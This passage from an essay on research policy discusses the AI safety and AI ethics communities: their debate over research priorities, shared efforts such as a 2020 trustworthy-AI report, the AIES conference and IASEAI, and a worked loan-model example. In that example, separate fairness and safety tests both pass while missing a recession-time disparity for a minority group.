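Suppose the loan model gains one point of reliability and one point of speed a year, starting from zero, and that X is 5 and Y is 10. Under either rule, the bank releases the model after five years, with a reliability of 5. If research doubles the yearly gain in reliability, the bank releases the model after two and a half years under Critch's rule, still with a reliability of 5. Under Christiano's rule, it releases the model after three years and four months, with a reliability of 6.7 and a speed of 3.3. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that it is roughly correct to treat it as the only factor. Neither offered data, and the answer may well differ between a bank and a maker of chatbots.

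Christiano also defended alignment research directly, arguing that if developers can better control what their systems try to do, there is less risk of very capable systems doing things that nobody wants. Another commenter, Nisan, used Critch's own argument to defend alignment research, suggesting that better alignment techniques might also legitimise the demand that companies not sell products that do what literally nobody wants.

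Rohin Shah's comment comes closest to a plan for joint work. He expected most governance demands to be for a property that is hard to define, such as fairness. Researchers would first have to work out which behaviour counts as fair, then train the system to behave that way, then make sure that it stays fair in every situation. The second step needs methods like preference learning and the third needs robustness, so the fields Critch scored low would help to deliver what he wanted from the fields he scored high. The first step is an obvious place for ethics researchers, although Shah did not say who should carry it out.

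Daniel Filan worried about the opposite mistake of treating every demand for accountability as legitimate. Established companies can shape regulations to keep out competitors, and some rules come from people who know little about what they are regulating. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands, but he still valued the GDPR because it established that governments could have a say in how companies use people's data.

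Everyone in this exchange cared about existential risk, but they disagreed about whether robustness deserved a score of 1 or a much higher one. Much of the disagreement was about companies and governments, and social scientists and lawyers might have had evidence about both. Critch acknowledged that he was not an expert in the social study of science and technology, and he cited little from it.

### A report, a conference and an association

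Some efforts brought people from both communities together. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report with nearly 60 authors, describes how outsiders could check AI developers' claims about their systems. Miles Brundage of OpenAI led it with colleagues there and at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so its leadership came mainly from the safety side. The authors also included Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Carina Prunkl and Pang Wei Koh, who had all worked on subjects that concern both communities.

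The report made ten recommendations, including that companies pay outsiders who find bias or safety problems, as many already do for security flaws, and share information about incidents. It also called for research on outside audits, interpretability work that would help auditors, and more computing power for universities. An auditor could use most of these measures to check claims about fairness or safety, which makes the report a better basis for cooperation than a list of shared topics. Brundage and several co-authors published a follow-up article in *Science* in 2021, but the group did not become a permanent research programme.

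AIES has lasted much longer. AAAI and the ACM, two professional bodies for computing, started the conference in 2018, and it reached its ninth edition in 2026. Its first chairs were an economist, a lawyer, a computer scientist from IBM and the philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The conference has given researchers credit for work that fits neither community neatly, such as Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper on the near-term and long-term divide. But a conference selects finished papers and does not normally fund new projects. AIES has also come to look like the ethics community's venue, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated it as one.

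The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) names both communities in its title. Stuart Russell, whose work on uncertain objectives belongs to AI safety, has led it since it began. Its second and latest conference was in Paris in February 2026, so it is too early to know whether it will last as AIES has. The workshop there on collaboration between disciplines is a reasonable start, but researchers who meet at such a workshop still have to find a year's salary for someone to do the work.

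These efforts provided a set of recommendations, a venue and a meeting place. None regularly paid for research teams with leaders from both communities. Collective Constitutional AI came closest to joint leadership, but it was a single experiment.

### A sensible division of labour?

There is a good case that researchers were right to keep most projects separate. A grant panel can more easily judge a proposal that has one clear aim. The best reviewers of a mathematical guarantee for a power grid are rarely the best reviewers of interviews with teenagers about their risk scores. Critch, who wanted safety researchers to learn from work on fairness, also argued against merging the fields under one label. He thought that preventing extinction deserved direct attention and should not be confused with the safety of self-driving cars, and that people in each field would resent having their subject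 treated as another name for someone else's.

In a comment on his post, Vanessa Kosoy offered a way to decide how far to divide the work. She distinguished aligning one system with one user from aligning all AI systems with society as a whole. The effort each problem deserves depends on how fast it would progress anyway, how hard it is, and whether progress on one has to wait for the other. By this reasoning, separate teams make sense when each can finish its part without knowing what the other has found.

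Some problems do not divide this way. Suppose a fairness team and a safety team each test the bank's model. Group A makes up 90% of creditworthy applicants and group B makes up 10%. The table shows how many of these applicants the model wrongly refuses.

| | Group A | Group B | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 4% | 5% | 4.1% |
| Recession | 5% | 23% | 6.8% |

The fairness team requires that the model refuse no more than 5% of creditworthy applicants from any group in an ordinary year. The safety team requires that it refuse less than 7% of all creditworthy applicants in a recession. The model passes both tests, but in a recession it refuses nearly one in four creditworthy applicants from group B. Neither team made an error, and each could publish its result. *WILDS* showed the same pattern in real satellite images.

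A gap like this can sometimes be closed without joint leadership. The Texas team had proposed to study fairness under changing conditions with a grant from the fairness programme alone. NSF could easily have gone further. It could have asked safety applicants to report their results for the worst-served group wherever their systems affect people, and fairness applicants to repeat their tests under changed conditions. Either rule would have exposed the 23%. But the teams would still have had to agree on how many wrongful refusals the bank may accept in a recession, and a safety team working alone would have had little reason to ask anyone in group B.
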